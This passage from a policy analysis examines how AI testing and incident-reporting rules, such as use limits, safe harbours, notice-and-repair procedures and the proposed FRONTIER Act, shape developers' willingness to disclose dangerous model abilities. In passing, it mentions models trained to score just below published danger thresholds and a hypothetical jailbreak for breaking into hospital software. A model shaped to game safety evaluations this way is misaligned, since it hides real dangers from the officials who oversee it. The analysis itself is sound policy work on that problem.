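The blueprint would also have CAISI's director report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet official. The Commerce Secretary signed the June order against Anthropic, so this arrangement could separate two offices but leave one person in charge of both. CAISI's closer ties to the White House create a similar problem. A stronger rule would put the testers outside any department that can restrict models and let them pass on findings only in defined circumstances. An inspector general, who investigates misconduct inside an agency, could check who received each finding.

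Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* favoured having developers share information with a trusted third party outside both government and industry, and cited NASA's handling of pilots' reports as a precedent.

Separating evaluators from enforcers slows the government's response, because the people who can stop a launch hear of a danger later or not at all. It also weakens the testing requirement. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that under OpenAI's plan a developer could launch without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would bind developers only when CAISI had enough staff to finish on time. The government would then have to rely heavily on liability for severe harm to make developers heed the results.

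### Use limits and a federal channel for incidents

A use limit lets the government keep the information but restricts what officials may do with it. The most detailed example comes from proposals for a federal incident-reporting system. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national hub for reports of AI failures and security breaches. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues asked whether a laboratory that found a dangerous new ability in a model would tell the world, notify the government confidentially or "quietly patch it up before release".

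One of them, Satya Thallam, returned to the subject in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (2026), after that year's testing failures at OpenAI and Anthropic. He blamed the failures on faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented, and suggested that Congress set up a reporting regime. If he is right, one company's report could spare others the same mistake. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven dimensions of such a system's design, starting with its policy goal. The goal affects the case for a use limit, because a limit suits a system for learning from failures better than one for punishing them.

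The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, combines compulsory reports with a use limit. Developers of designated models would have seven days to tell the Commerce Secretary about serious incidents, dangerous cyber or weapons-related abilities, and disasters that only luck prevented. In return, they would get several protections:

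- No government, federal, state or local, could use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it.
- Nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer in court or in an administrative case.
- The report would be exempt from public-records requests, and submitting it would not waive trade-secret or legal privilege.
- If the Secretary passed the information to another agency, the same limits would apply there.

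Courts could enforce the second protection by refusing to admit the report. The public-records exemption addresses a concern unrelated to penalties. AI vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that competitors might obtain their forms. The drawback is that journalists and researchers cannot check whether officials handled a report well, and victims of a harm lose a useful document, though they could still sue using other evidence.

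The bill protects only reports and material that a developer creates solely to prepare them, so investigators could still obtain ordinary internal test results. A model submitted to CAISI for a voluntary test does not count as a report under the bill. The Secretary would also have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or continuing serious risk, which would make a leak more likely.

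### Safe harbours for good-faith sharing

A safe harbour applies whatever the source of the evidence, unlike a use limit. The workshop's 22 experts thought that, without protection from legal or reputational consequences, a developer, evaluator or government body may have strong reasons to suppress information about a way an AI system could cause harm, if no one has a remedy yet. They recommended safe harbours for good-faith reporting but left the design to others. This is informed opinion about incentives and isn't based on measurements.

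A clear record that a developer knew of a flaw can help someone who later sues it. A safe harbour could stop plaintiffs and regulators from using that knowledge against a developer that reported the flaw promptly and completely and did not launch recklessly afterwards. The developer would raise the safe harbour as a defence, and a court would decide whether it had met the conditions.

Legal protection has to be explicit. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found no safe harbour for good-faith security research in any of ten state measures. Connecticut's law came closest, because it defines a cyberattack as unauthorised access. An authorised test therefore falls outside the risks a developer must plan for, but nothing stops the developer from treating the tester as an attacker and blocking the work.

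Broad safe harbours would let careless companies escape responsibility by reporting a danger and then doing little about it. OpenAI's blueprint rejects blanket safe harbours for this reason, even though OpenAI would benefit from them.

### When the test itself may break export law

Some sharing is legally risky even before a test produces a result. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argued in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that testing models for dangerous biological abilities can breach export law even if it happens entirely within the United States. Many of the best specialists are foreign nationals, so the deemed export rule may apply when, for example, a Canadian researcher in San Francisco gets a model to describe how to make ricin.

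Developers don't need a Commerce Department licence to share certain biological technologies with people from the 43 countries of the Australia Group, which cooperates against chemical and biological weapons. The State Department's rules on military technology, which also apply, have almost no exceptions for biological agents. A first licence from either department can take a month or more, but developers want to finish testing in weeks. Those who need a licence can delay the launch, use only American testers, or risk penalties.

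In October 2025 OpenAI listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked the White House for a general authorisation. Bloomfield and his co-authors proposed official guidance and a narrow safe harbour for approved organisations, which would have to screen staff, limit foreign testers to those from low-risk countries, open their records to the government and undergo regular audits. The two departments would enforce those conditions but give up case-by-case control over who sees some very sensitive biological information.

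The same law also gives developers a reason to test, because if a public model gives controlled information to foreign users, that might itself be an illegal export. The argument is based on the wording of the rules and on OpenAI's complaint, not on a prosecution. But this safe harbour harms the public less than most safe harbours do, because it protects developers when they look for a danger and still lets officials act on what they find.

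### Notice and time to repair

Anthropic says it had 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model, sets out a slower procedure. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary would have to give the developer notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary could skip these steps if the danger was too imminent to allow them, but would have to explain why in writing.

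A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary "bears the burden of justifying the order" (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). After that, a federal court in Washington could review a final order.

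The bill sets no minimum time for repair, so an official could allow only a few hours. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. The June controls lasted 18 days and could have ended without a judge considering them. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

A guaranteed repair period delays action against a danger that may be real. The delay matters much less before launch, when the public does not yet have the model. A sensible rule could therefore allow weeks for an unreleased model and hours for one already in use.

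### Published criteria and graded responses

Developers can plan for a restriction more easily if they know what would trigger it. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". Published criteria would let a developer estimate its chance of a damaging finding and give a court something to compare with the official decision.

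Under the FRONTIER Act, if the Secretary has published methods for judging a danger, he must apply them before making the finding that supports a final order. But the emergency section doesn't require him to publish any, and he can issue a provisional order without them.

The bill is better on graded responses. An order could cover only certain users, uses or ways of accessing the model, or apply only while a particular safeguard was missing. Officials could block a model's hacking functions, for example, and leave the rest on sale. They could start with a private recommendation, then move to a limited release, and suspend the model fully only for dangers that neither step would contain.

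Publishing criteria also carries risks, because developers may train a model to score just below a threshold, and attackers may learn which abilities worry the government. Officials could publish the kinds and severity of harm that would justify each response, and keep the test questions secret.

### Smaller penalties for developers that come forward

Kaplow and Shavell's theory and the EPA's Audit Policy both support lower penalties for those who report first. The Commerce Department or a court could apply these lower penalties. Moran's bill has a weak version of this approach. The Secretary could fine a developer up to $2 million a day for breaking the reporting rules, but would have to consider any good-faith effort to comply.

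Reducing penalties for developers that report a flaw does little if most of their loss comes from the restriction itself. In the first row of the earlier table, a damaging finding cost a developer $500 million. If $100 million of this came from fines and bad publicity, and officials waived all of it, the expected extra cost of sharing would fall from $80 million to $60 million, still twice the benefit. To make the developer share, officials would also have to raise the cost of late discovery from $500 million to $1.25 billion. Reduced penalties for reporting would then work only if developers that stayed silent faced very large ones, which could ruin a developer that had honestly missed a flaw.

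### The objection that a government cannot promise to do nothing

Officials who learn that a model can shut down hospital networks have a duty to protect the people in those hospitals, so they could not responsibly promise in advance not to act on what developers share. Developers would also doubt such a promise, because officials would have the most reason to break it when the danger was greatest.

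Defenders of immunity can argue that promising not to act on disclosed flaws could improve safety on average. If a developer would share a model only with that promise, then without it officials would never learn of a flaw, and the developer might not either. But an official who knows about a flaw cannot act as though the developer had kept it secret, and the public would not forgive one who did.

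Moran's bill allows for the objection. Its use limit would not stop the Secretary "or any other agency" from using a report to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. This exception is sensible, but it also covers the kind of action that developers fear most. Officials could have described the June export controls as preventing such a risk.

Officials can make better promises about how they will act, none of which require them to ignore a danger. They can agree not to punish a developer for what it reported, not to expose its secrets, and to let it try to fix the problem first. They can also spend the time before launch protecting likely victims, as Ball and Frazier proposed.

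### A serious finding ten days before launch

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of promise matters. A developer gives CAISI a model three weeks before launch. After 11 days, the testers find a jailbreak that would let an unskilled user break into software that thousands of hospitals run. Training a classifier to block the jailbreak takes 14 days, and each day of delay costs the developer $10 million. The other figures come from the first row of the earlier table and from the example of a shallow test.

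Without legal protection, officials block the launch that afternoon without explaining what would satisfy them, and lift the restriction 50 days after the planned launch date. The public is safe from this flaw, but the developer has lost $500 million and will consider that loss when deciding whether to share its next model.

Under **full immunity**, officials have promised to take no action against the developer or the model. The developer can launch on time and finish the repair four days later, leaving hospitals exposed for those four days. It might wait, but it could change its mind if a rival launches that week. CISA can warn the hospitals, though many could not secure their systems in ten days.

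Under **notice with time to repair**, officials describe the flaw to the developer privately and allow 21 days to fix it. The developer cannot launch the model until testers confirm the repair, and officials can restrict the model if the flaw isn't repaired in time. The launch is four days late, which costs $40 million, and the public never gets the flawed version.

The table gives the developer's average gain or loss from each choice about its next model, if it expects the same treatment.

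| Rule | Full test | Shallow test | Withhold | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | −$70m | −$15m | −$20m | Shallow test |
| Full immunity | $30m | $10m | −$20m | Full test |
| Notice and repair | $22m | $8m | −$20m | Full test |

Suppose developers make this choice for 100 models, 20 of which have a flaw this serious. With no protection, shallow tests find five of the flaws, and officials later learn of three more but miss the other 12. Under either of the other rules, the testers find all 20 before launch, but only the notice-and-repair rule ensures that developers also fix them before launch.

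The developer prefers the full test only if a finding costs it less than about $133 million, which here means a repair of up to 23 days. Some dangers may be impossible for any classifier to contain, and a developer that suspects its model has one would still prefer a shallow test.

It also depends on how often officials use an emergency exception to skip the notice. If a skipped notice costs the developer the full $500 million, the developer returns to shallow tests once it expects officials to skip the notice in more than about one case in five.

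### Whether one agency can bind the others

That one-in-five limit applies to the whole government. Suppose six offices could each stop or delay a launch, and each has a 5% chance of doing so without notice after a serious finding. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. If one office binds itself completely, the chance falls only to about 23%, which is still above the limit, so the developer still chooses the shallow test. CAISI could therefore keep its word every time and still not reassure developers.

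Congress could create the same problem by passing two bills sponsored by Moran. In July, Moran joined Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, in sponsoring the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). If both bills became law, a developer's confidential report to the Commerce Department could lead to a shutdown order from Homeland Security, because the use limit has an exception for public safety.

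The FRONTIER Act would deal with this more directly by making its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. This is the strongest promise in any of these proposals because it would bind offices that a testing agreement cannot bind.

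The bill still has gaps. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Officials who cited another reason, such as Chinese access to a model, could argue that the limit did not apply. Informal requests are also hard to challenge. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol because officials asked, and a company that depends on their goodwill is unlikely to sue over such a request. Wilson Sonsini noted that the president can also still demand information from companies about commercial technology that affects national security.

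A promise is weaker still when no statute backs it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022 to investigate major hacks. The board had no basis in statute, and a departmental memo dissolved it in January 2025, in the middle of an investigation. If developers had relied on assurances from such a body, nobody would have been left to honour them.

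Even under a good statute, developers can't know in advance how often officials will decide that a danger is too imminent for notice, but they could learn this from the government's record. The FRONTIER Act would require a report to Congress at least twice a year on every emergency order and the outcome of every hearing. The Secretary would also have to send Congress his reasons each time he skipped notice. If Congress published the number of times this happened, developers could compare it with the number of serious findings and judge how reliable the promise of notice is.
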